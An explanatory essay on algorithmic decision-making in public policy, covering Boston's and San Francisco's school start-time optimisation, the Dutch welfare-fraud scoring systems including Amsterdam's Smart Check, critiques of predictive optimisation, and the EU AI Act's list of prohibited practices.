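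Many of the angry parents already supported later high school starts, WBUR reported. They understood the benefit to teenagers but objected to the changes their own children would have to make. The consultation also seems to have focused on the wrong question. Parents had complained about dismissals after 4:00, but that didn't mean they wanted dismissals before 2:00. The Boston Education Justice Alliance, a campaign group, complained in the Bay State Banner that nobody had asked parents whether they would accept earlier starts for elementary schools.

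### Did privileged families block a fairer plan?

Some evidence supports this. The MIT researchers noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier areas, and that schools with more disadvantaged students had answered the district's survey at lower rates. Under the old timetable, 39 per cent of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, and white students were the only group for whom this was the most common slot. The plan would have raised the share of students starting in that slot to about 54 per cent in every major racial group.

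These figures also weaken the explanation, because white students as a group would have gained too. The families who lost were those whose schools moved to a bad time, and some were poor. Although the district had equalised the times, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice opposed the plan because poorer households have less flexibility to rearrange their work and childcare.

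### Did the district have the authority?

The School Committee could legally set start times, but it approved the aims before parents had seen what they would mean for their children. A parent might well have endorsed every aim and still rejected the timetable. Karp, Lucy's father, used the saying "You can't get to a good place in a bad way" to object to the process in his article *BPS Parent*. The American kidney committee, by contrast, published projections for specific rules and took comments before its board voted.

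The district could reply that parents had not authorised the old timetable either. It had survived only because the district ignored its own policy of rotating the slots. If every change needs the support of the families it hurts, those with the best times keep them, and most high school students still start before 8:00. Districts that change start times one school at a time can do worse, because the best-connected schools may get what they want first.

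This is a strong argument against giving each family a veto, but it does not justify announcing the times the day after the vote or refusing to reconsider any school's time. Publishing a draft timetable before the vote, with a way to challenge it, would have let the committee see the losses before it decided and given someone a chance to notice the problem at the Henderson.

The same researchers also optimised the district's bus routes. Parents did not vote on those either, but the district kept them. Rides stayed about as long as before, and the district removed fewer than half of the 120 buses it could have done without. People seem willing to let officials optimise without asking them when their own lives change little. A plan that changes the start times of most of a city's schools needs a clearer mandate, so stability and authority are probably two parts of the same problem.

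### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020, the chief of operations for San Francisco's public schools asked Delarue for help with start times. The district's 133 schools had been starting at as many as 18 different times. Delarue worked with Martin, who had also been on the Boston project, and Zhen Lian, now at Yale.

According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the researchers used a much simpler estimate of bus costs in San Francisco, so the computer could produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it had taken in Boston. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand timetables that were "good enough", meaning that they fit the bus budget, rather than looking for the best one. They then built a tool in a Google spreadsheet where officials could tick boxes for the conditions they cared about and see which timetables remained. In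 effect, bus costs became mostly a constraint, and officials used their own priorities to choose among the timetables that met it.

According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), the tool also showed officials how each choice affected "the disruption to existing routines". Boston's aims had not included this disruption.

By April 2021 the district had chosen a timetable in which schools would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. The district expected to save nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. The new times took effect in August 2021, although the district's page on the change (SFUSD, 2022) shows that three schools for younger children switched a year later.

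In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin call these the first start-time changes in the United States to come from optimisation. They argue that projects like this stall when officials and researchers repeatedly wait for each other. In their model, districts gain more from tools that officials can use alone than from a faster algorithm or more productive staff.

### What parents thought a year later

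In spring 2022 the district surveyed families and staff at its elementary and K–8 schools, which take children up to about age 14. INFORMS, the association for operations researchers that published the study, says a majority approved of the changes. It puts the number of people in the survey at nearly 28,000, while Delarue and colleagues put it at about 27,000.

*Surprise?* (2023), a student poster by Shrey Patel that analyses the survey, counts only 6,304 responses. The larger figures may refer to the people invited. The overall response rate would then be about 23 per cent, which is consistent with the poster's rates for individual schools, from under 10 to almost 50 per cent. Adjusting the results to match the district's population changed them very little, but that adjustment cannot correct the results if unhappy or contented parents were more likely to reply.

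Parents' average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Satisfaction depended heavily on whether their school got the start time they preferred.

| The start time a parent got | Average satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|
| First choice of the three | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Satisfaction also varied by race, from 3.68 among Pacific Islanders and 3.41 among Asian respondents to 2.98 among African Americans and 2.90 among American Indians and Alaska Natives. San Francisco's timetable did not please everybody, but the people who lost out tolerated it, or at least did not manage to overturn it.

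### What else was different in San Francisco

Boston's officials could abandon their plan and keep the old times, but San Francisco's could not do so for long, because a 2019 California law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. The district had to comply by autumn 2022. The law also settled part of the question of who had the authority to decide, since elected legislators had already chosen later starts for teenagers. Parents could still argue about how to comply, and the district still set elementary start times, but nobody there had to justify later starts for teenagers from scratch.

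The schools were also teaching online in 2020–21 because of the pandemic. Families would have to rebuild their routines anyway when classrooms reopened, so a new start time disrupted them much less. Delarue called it an opportunity to start with a clean slate.

Boston's plan, however, would have given families about nine months between the decision and the new school year, while San Francisco's gave them about four. Short notice alone therefore cannot be enough to make a new timetable fail.

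With only two cities, which differed in many ways, nobody can say how much of San Francisco's success came from the spreadsheet. A better test would be a district where classrooms were open, so families had something to lose, and where no legal deadline applied, so officials could leave start times unchanged.

### Giving officials an answer or a tool

Boston's officials, like San Francisco's, saw many timetables and picked one. *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will* (Sparks, 2019) reports Martin as saying that the algorithm can show trade-offs but cannot make a political decision. Unlike Boston's officials, San Francisco's could test an idea themselves in under a minute, so they could discover what they cared about by seeing timetables they disliked.

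This matters because people often can't state their objectives in advance. An official might leave stability off a list of aims, then remember it on seeing a kindergarten's start time move by two hours. A timetable chosen this way may need a few more buses than the best one, which seems a small drawback for San Francisco. An interactive tool is probably better whenever people still disagree about the aims. Ordinary optimisation suits a problem like bus routing, where most people agree on what counts as better.

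But San Francisco's tool was for officials, and it gave parents no more power over the result than parents had in Boston. Goodman suggests that a model could show families how changing their own school's time would affect everyone else. Such a tool is becoming easier to build. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on AI agents for optimisation, includes a sample conversation about San Francisco schools. In it, a parent gives up on a 7:50 start because it would disturb too many others. The parent then asks about 8:40, and the agent finds a timetable that moves schools by 11.5 minutes on average.

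A tool like this could have shown parents at the Henderson what other schools would have to give up for their school to keep its 8:30 start. The parents would still have needed someone at the district with the power and the obligation to consider changing the schedule.

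## Welfare-fraud scores in the Netherlands

Several Dutch authorities used algorithms to estimate which individual parents or welfare recipients were most likely to be getting money they weren't entitled to. Hardly anyone minds the government preventing fraud, but people objected to what happened to those with high scores, and some doubted that a calculation should put anyone under suspicion at all.

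| System | What it predicted | From what data | What a high score led to | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tax authority's childcare-benefit model | Which claims were probably incorrect | Details of the claim and the parent, including whether the parent was Dutch | An official checked the claim, and payments could stop in the meantime | The authority dropped it in 2020 |
| SyRI, a national system | Who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud | Linked records from several agencies, for example on work, tax, housing and debts | A report that the person was worth investigating | A court struck down the law behind it in 2020 |
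| Rotterdam's welfare model | Which people already on welfare were probably breaking the rules | More than 300 facts, including caseworkers' impressions | An investigation | The city stopped using it |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Which new welfare applications needed investigating | 15 facts about the applicant | An investigator looked at the application | The city abandoned it after a pilot in 2023 |

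### Three systems that failed

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) cites the childcare scandal and SyRI as evidence that algorithms without proper safeguards lead to discrimination and arbitrary decisions. In the childcare scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Some fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The algorithm was only one of the causes. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, and made parents repay a full year's benefit over small mistakes, a rule that a more accurate model would not have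 changed.

SyRI (System Risk Indication) ended with a court ruling in February 2020. The District Court of The Hague accepted that the government may fight fraud, but ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose how the system calculated risk, so neither the judges nor the people under suspicion could check it. The court was able to rule without knowing whether the scores were accurate.

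Rotterdam's model ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city admitted that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. By most accounts, the city stopped using the model in 2021 after criticism from its own audit office, although the Pulitzer Center's article attributes the decision to a 2023 journalistic investigation. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, asked ministers whether they shared the audit office's conclusion that data-protection law was not enough to ensure the ethics and quality of algorithms.

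### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and wanted to learn from these failures. The city had also had a failure of its own, a "Fraud Scorecard" it had used for years that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

Caseworkers read every welfare application in the city and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. An investigation can delay money that applicants badly need, and more than half find nothing wrong. The city hoped that by using an algorithm instead of caseworkers to pick cases, it could investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

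The designers trained their model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a score from facts such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and any application scoring above 0.56 went to the investigators. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so that staff could see what had raised a score.

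A flag led to human review, not directly to the loss of a benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's public entry on the tool in the Algorithm Register, one investigator first checked whether the flag made sense, a second carried out the investigation, and an official from another department made the decision.

The training data covered only applications that somebody had already found suspicious. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of cases. The city conceded that the labels were partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that a model trained on past investigations would pick up the investigators' biases.

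### Four ways to count wrongful suspicion

Amsterdam wanted the model to treat groups equally, so it had to decide what to equalise. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
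| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. It thought the share of flags that were wrong was more a measure of efficiency than of harm.

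A choice of this kind is hard to avoid. Suppose 100 applications from one group include 60 with serious errors, and 100 from another group include 40. A tool catches half the faulty applications in each group, and a third of its flags are wrong in both. It flags 30 faulty and 15 sound applications in the first group, and 20 faulty and 10 sound ones in the second. Because the first group has only 40 sound applications, the tool flags 38 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent of the 60 in the second group. To close that gap, the tool would have to catch a different share of the faulty applications in each group, or a larger share of its flags would have to be wrong in one group.

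The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

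Amsterdam then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They were biased too, but in the other direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch people more often than foreigners.

To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to faulty applications from people with a Western nationality and to sound applications from people with a non-Western one, and less weight to all other cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and that full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, did even worse.

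### What the people on welfare said

Amsterdam consulted widely on the project. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's Personal Data Commission approved it, but the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, did not. The city presented its plan to the council in late 2021, and the members were still opposed after two more meetings. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop, arguing that it was disproportionate to process everyone's personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

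The designers responded by removing age and some other variables. This dealt with one of the council's complaints, that some variables were discriminatory, but its members had asked the city not to score people at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that they would have agreed to any version, and he may well be right. The elected city council heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt it was being informed rather than asked.

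Some of this resistance probably has little to do with how the systems are designed. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which even a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare decisions by AI.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city, objected to the idea that engineers could build fairness into the system. Reweighting might help migrants as a group but leave migrant women worse off, and fixing that might still leave migrant women in certain neighbourhoods worse off. With enough overlapping groups, nobody can check them all. This is a good argument against claiming that a model is free of bias, but it applies equally to caseworkers. De Zwart also questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, an objection that does not apply equally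 to caseworkers.

### The pilot

In mid-2023 Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the journalists, it led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been, although it had been 20 per cent more accurate in internal tests. The bias also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners.

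The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low, since suspicious cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but chance may have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would occur in nearly one pilot in five. If the rates were 18 and 22 per cent instead, a gap at least that large would occur in only about one in twenty.

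A summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable to the tool. It says the city's final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. Neither account can establish how the model compared with caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced their screening during the pilot, so nobody knows which of the same 1,600 applications they would have flagged.

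In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check project because the city could not rule out discrimination. Its developers had wanted about another year of testing. The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### The argument against predictive optimisation

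Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that the whole approach behind such scores is mistaken, which would mean Amsterdam was not simply unlucky. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 apparent examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and closely examined eight, covering bail, child protection, hiring, student support, loans, suicide prevention, medical care and life insurance.

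Developers of these tools typically promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues found seven recurring flaws that undermine those promises, with at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight cases. They conclude that any such system should count as illegitimate until its developer justifies how it avoids them. (They picked the eight for how widespread they were and how much they mattered to people's lives, and some of the evidence is circumstantial, so the review can't show that every tool of this kind has all seven flaws.)

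A useful test is to imagine that someone invents a perfect predictor.

| Flaw | Example | With a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student will probably leave school because the family is moving, so extra teaching won't help | Remains |
| The tool predicts a stand-in for what matters | Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests | Remains, unless the tool predicts the real thing |
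| The training data don't match the place of use | A bail tool went into areas with less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its data | Disappears |
| People's lives are hard to predict | COMPAS, the American bail tool, had 137 facts and did about as well as a formula with two | Disappears |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS gave more false alarms for Black defendants | The false alarms disappear, but the inequality behind the predictions remains |
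| People can't contest the decision | Dutch parents couldn't correct false data about them | Nobody needs to correct errors, but people may still want to challenge the rule |
| People change their behaviour (Goodhart's law) | Ranking kidney patients by life-years rewards those whose kidneys fail young | Tricks stop working, but real changes for the worse remain |

Mismatched data and unpredictable lives are, at least in principle, technical problems. Better data can reduce the mismatch, but perhaps not the unpredictability, since some crimes happen on the spur of the moment. The other flaws come at least partly from how an institution uses predictions, so a better model can't remove them.

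Wang and colleagues give most emphasis to the difference between predicting an outcome and deciding what to do about it. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues had argued in 2015 that some policy problems need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, needs to know if it will rain, and taking it won't change the weather. Wang and colleagues looked for real policies like this and found none. Setting higher bail, for instance, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. Similarly, a welfare investigation that delays someone's first payment could push them into debt.

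They also imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a driving test and a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But families can't plan because they don't know when a child will qualify, teenagers who fail are bullied, and some people move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their scores. A fixed age of 16 is crude, but everyone knows it and eventually reaches it.

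Smart Check fits Wang and colleagues' definition badly. It was trained on investigators' past verdicts on whether an application was already faulty, and did not forecast anyone's future. They call this automating judgement and treat it as a separate category with its own problems, mainly that the model reproduces the prejudices of the people it copies. The childcare model, which they use to illustrate the lack of contestability, also judged claims that parents had already made. Their argument therefore applies to the Dutch systems mostly by analogy, although Amsterdam's unrepresentative data and shifting biases closely resemble items on their list.

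### Statistics about a group as evidence about one person

De Zwart's doubt about judging people from data has a long history in legal philosophy. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. The chance that he sneaked in is 50.1 per cent, and a civil court normally needs only to find that a claim is more likely true than not. Yet most people feel the court should not make him pay.

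David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the organisers' evidence is inadequate because it would be the same if this man had bought a ticket. Good evidence is sensitive to the truth about the person. A bank statement showing undeclared wages would not exist if a welfare applicant had earned nothing, but the number of addresses on her file would be the same whether or not she was hiding income.

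Defenders of statistical evidence, such as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, reply that all evidence is probabilistic. A court believes an eyewitness because eyewitnesses are usually right, even though the witness might have identified the same man if he were innocent. A carefully designed score could well be more reliable than a nervous witness.

It also matters what the score is used for. Nobody should lose a benefit because of how many addresses they have had, but officials need less evidence to investigate someone than to punish them. In Amsterdam, investigators had to find proof about the applicant before officials could refuse the benefit, whereas the tax authority could stop a parent's payments during a check. The argument from statistical evidence is therefore strong against the tax authority's practice and much weaker against Amsterdam's, though an unannounced home visit is still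 a lot to put someone through because of a correlation.

### Would people decide better?

After Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept, because the old process had many of the faults that critics had found in the model. The city promised a report on its staff's biases but has postponed it several times. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, describes the safeguards for human decisions. A second person checks each decision, and staff don't ask about or record religion or origin. Not collecting this information protects applicants' privacy but makes it difficult to find out whether staff treat people differently based on their origin.

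The best-known evidence against human judgement comes from New York's courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial based on the risk that they will not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 to train an algorithm to predict this risk and to simulate its decisions. The algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 25 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without any increase in missed dates. It could also have improved on the judges' results while jailing smaller shares of Black and Hispanic defendants.

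The main difficulty was that nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since cases went to judges more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, until the total share jailed matched that of the strict judges. This method requires outcomes only for defendants who had been released.

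The gains were still simulated. Judges may care about things other than missed court dates, such as whether a defendant will lose a job, and an algorithm that ignores these has an easier task. The comparison also assumed jail was the remedy. Wang and colleagues object that courts could look for ways to help defendants turn up, which ranking defendants by risk does nothing to encourage.

Later studies of judges working with algorithms had mixed results. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported in 2023 that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in only some cases. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following it automatically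 would have made them worse. Whether machines beat people seems to depend on the tool and on the judge. There is also reason to distrust gains calculated from old cases, since Smart Check's advantage in testing had apparently vanished by the time Amsterdam tried it on real applicants.

Dutch caseworkers are inconsistent. The Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie, the national labour inspectorate, interviewed 18 of them in nine municipalities and discussed invented cases with them for a report that reached parliament in July 2026. They differed in how far they adapted welfare decisions to people's circumstances, even within the same municipality, and the inspectorate warned that this can lead to unequal treatment. The study is too small to show how large the differences are, and it examined how flexible caseworkers are, not whom they suspect of fraud. Three of the nine municipalities did not routinely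 hold an intake interview, so leaving decisions to caseworkers does not guarantee that they talk to the applicant.

Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked the journalists why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than officials. One reason is that a faulty model repeats its mistake with every similar applicant, while someone who meets a prejudiced caseworker may get a fairer one next time. But that consistency also makes a model's bias easier to find. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model.

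### Is a bad score an illegitimate one?

Stone and Mittelstadt's objection that inaccuracy and unfairness are not the same as illegitimacy also applies to Wang and colleagues' argument. Dutch law makes municipalities responsible for checking welfare applications, so Amsterdam had the authority to check them whether or not Smart Check worked.

"Illegitimate by default" is therefore too strong a label for a tool whose main fault is that it predicts badly. The label fits better when people can't contest a tool's decisions, because an agency's power is legitimate only if people can find out what it has done to them and object. SyRI was authorised by statute and still failed for roughly this reason.

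The objection does not defeat the practical proposal by Wang and colleagues that developers and agencies should show a tool is harmless before they use it, instead of leaving its victims to prove the harm afterwards. It is reasonable to expect this even of an agency that has every right to investigate people. Dutch public bodies do not yet seem to meet that expectation, judging by a survey by Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*. Those that select cases by automated risk scoring had generally not considered the risk of discrimination explicitly while developing their tools, and some were still working out which tools they had. Only 36 organisations answered in full, so the findings are indicative.

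### Random checks, clearer rules and offers of help

An agency that doesn't want to rank people by suspicion can check everyone, as Amsterdam did until 2007 by visiting every applicant at home. It can also check people at random, which gives everyone the same chance of being investigated without accusing anyone.

Choosing people to investigate at random, though, means accepting more undetected fraud and more investigations of honest people than with a tool that is right one time in three. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 30 of them fraudulently, and the city can investigate 70. A random draw will catch 2 of the 30 on average, and the other 68 people investigated will be honest. The tool will catch 23, and 47 honest people will be investigated.

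Random checks make more sense as a small part of the total. If the city chose 10 of its 70 cases at random, it would gradually learn how common errors are among applications that nobody finds suspicious, and which groups its targeted checks miss. Smart Check's designers had no such data.

Clearer rules leave fewer errors to find. Aartsen (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Aartsen (Werk en Participatie)*, told parliament that since January 2026 the welfare application has been simpler for everyone and shorter for people returning to welfare. The changes should also make procedures more alike between municipalities, but the government will not review how they work in practice until 2028. Where officials do have to prioritise, Wang and colleagues note that a well-designed formula simple enough to work out by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning. An agency could publish such a formula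 so that applicants could check their own results. Clear rules are not enough, though, since the rule that made parents repay a whole year of childcare benefit was also clear.

Amsterdam has also tried to make people's mistakes less costly to them. In the 2024 draft letter, the city promises to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest error, with lower fines. This would help people whether a caseworker or an algorithm picked them out.

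De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The city already uses data in somewhat similar ways, none of which require predicting who will misbehave. One tool fetches recipients' income figures so they no longer have to fill in an error-prone form, according to the Algorithm Register. Under another scheme, creditors tell the city about residents with payment problems, and a counsellor tries to reach each of them within 14 days. Since July 2025, another tool has picked out requests that qualify for relief from city taxes, though an official still makes the decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*.

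When such a system wrongly picks someone out, that person usually just gets an unnecessary phone call. Missing a person who needed help is more serious, and that person may never find out. If there are too few counsellors for everyone, officials again have to rank people, and unequal errors between groups matter again. Even then, better prediction may not be the best use of money. Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Juan Carlos Perdomo studied German unemployment records in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), and found that once an agency has a rough predictor, paying for more capacity can reach more of the people in greatest need than making the predictor more accurate. IJmker similarly said that the money spent on Smart Check could have gone on hiring more people to talk to residents.

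## The European Union's list of forbidden AI practices

Amsterdam's decision to drop Smart Check did not stop other cities from building the same tool. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further and makes some uses of AI illegal in all member states. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Most face few rules or none. High-risk systems, such as many of those that help decide on loans or benefits, are legal if their makers and users meet certain requirements. Article 5 lists the practices that are forbidden. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), these practices "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and Union values". Like the American limit on the QALY, the list rules out certain ways of making decisions no matter how much they would achieve.

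Nearly all the bans cover both selling and using a system. The Act exempts research on products that have not reached the market, people who use AI for purely personal reasons, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Ten prohibitions

The list had eight items until a July 2026 amendment added two. The table summarises the wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

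| Practice | What the law forbids | Exceptions in the ban itself |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Distorting people's decisions by subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if significant harm is likely | None |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting the behaviour of people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely | None |
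| Social scoring | Scoring people on behaviour or traits, then treating them worse in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | None |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on facts about a crime |
| Face scraping | Building face-recognition databases from pictures gathered indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | None |
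| Emotion inference | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric sorting | Inferring race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality from bodily data | Labelling lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
| Live face recognition | Police use in public places | Finding some victims, missing people and suspects, and preventing attacks |
| Intimate images | Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Edits that expose no more of the body and leave any sexual activity unchanged |
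| Child sexual abuse material | Making or altering it | Uses that national law allows, such as police investigations |

Of the practices on the list, social scoring, crime prediction and emotion inference are the most similar to how welfare agencies, courts and employers already use scores. The bans on these three work differently from one another.

| | Social scoring | Crime prediction | Emotion inference |
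|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evaluating or classifying people | Estimating the risk that a person will offend | Identifying emotions or intentions |
| Method | Data on behaviour or traits over a period of time | Profiling or personality traits alone | Bodily data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm |
| Setting | Anywhere, public or private | Mainly the police and those acting for them | Workplaces and education, including applicants |
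| Harm required | Worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting | None | None |
| What stays legal | Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose | Predictions about places or companies, and support for fact-based human assessments | Medical and safety uses |

### Social scoring

The law allows most of the scoring that banks and insurers do every day. Whether a score is illegal depends on what it leads to. The European Commission gives the example of a municipality that rates how trustworthy its residents are, based on late library books, rubbish put out on the wrong day and too little volunteering, and withdraws benefits from people who score badly. This is forbidden because the punishment is far too severe for the behaviour.

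A car insurer may record how its customers drive and charge more to those who speed. The data and the consequence both relate to driving, and the increase must be proportionate to the risk. But an insurer may not set the price of life insurance using unrelated information about customers' spending that it got from a bank. Both insurers aim to match prices to risk.

The meaning of "unrelated" is less clear. Spending might predict early death very well, but if correlation were enough to make data relevant, the ban would forbid almost nothing, because modellers tend to keep only the variables that predict. Someone therefore has to judge relevance in another way, for example by asking whether customers could reasonably have expected an insurer to see the data. The European Commission treats a person's internet connection as irrelevant to benefit fraud, apparently regardless of how well it predicts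 fraud.

The guidelines also include an example of a forbidden practice that closely resembles the Dutch childcare scandal. Even singling someone out for an extra inspection counts as unfavourable treatment. But an agency may estimate the risk of fraud from relevant data that it collected lawfully. Amsterdam's Smart Check used facts such as assets and earlier benefits, so it would probably have been allowed. The benefit recipients who asked the city not to score anyone could not have relied on the ban.

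### The Chinese example

The most sweeping system that the European Commission classes as forbidden is one in which a government rates all its citizens on their social contacts, purchases, online activity and whether they pay bills on time. People with low scores find it harder to travel, rent a flat or get a job. Many people in the West believe that China runs this system.

Researchers who have studied Chinese policy closely, such as Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and the analyst Vincent Brussee, report that China has no single national score for individuals. "Social credit" is a loose name for many separate records and blacklists, and much of it concerns companies. The best-known blacklist names people who have disobeyed a court judgment, often by not paying a debt, and stops them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Some towns have tried points schemes, such as Rongcheng on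 the east coast, which gave each resident 1,000 points and adjusted the total for good and bad deeds. These schemes stayed local, and little of what is called social credit depends on AI.

The court blacklist restricts travel as a penalty for unpaid debt, which is close to what the European ban is meant to prevent. But a list that clerks compile from court records is not an AI system, so a European government that copied it would probably not violate Article 5. In a 2018 online survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, about 80 per cent of Chinese respondents approved of social credit. However, people living under an authoritarian government may be reluctant to criticise it, and even sincere approval is evidence only of descriptive legitimacy.

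### Predicting crimes from a profile

The ban on crime prediction rests on the principle that the authorities should judge people by what they have actually done. In its guidelines, the European Commission describes a police tool that estimates which children will commit violent or property offences. A child can get a high score just because a brother or friend has one, and the police then monitor the child. The Commission considers this tool likely to be illegal.

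By contrast, a judge may use a risk score when deciding whether someone accused of a serious crime should be detained before trial, even if the tool considers age, income and employment. The difference is that the defendant is already before a court because of evidence about a particular crime, while the child may have done nothing. This fits the idea that good evidence should be sensitive to the truth about the person. The brother's record is not, because it would be the same whether or not the boy was planning a burglary.

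But the defendant's age and income would also be the same whether or not he was going to reoffend. Evidence of the earlier crime gives the court a reason to consider detaining him, but it does not make the rest of the score better evidence of what he will do. COMPAS, one of the main targets of the case against predictive optimisation, looks much like this permitted tool.

The word "solely" is also hard to apply. A system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status is illegal, but the police could add another fact, such as an old conviction for shoplifting. The European Commission wants any such addition to be "real, substantial and meaningful", which presumably excludes the shoplifting conviction. However, the Act contains no such test, and nobody has specified how much of a score the extra facts must determine.

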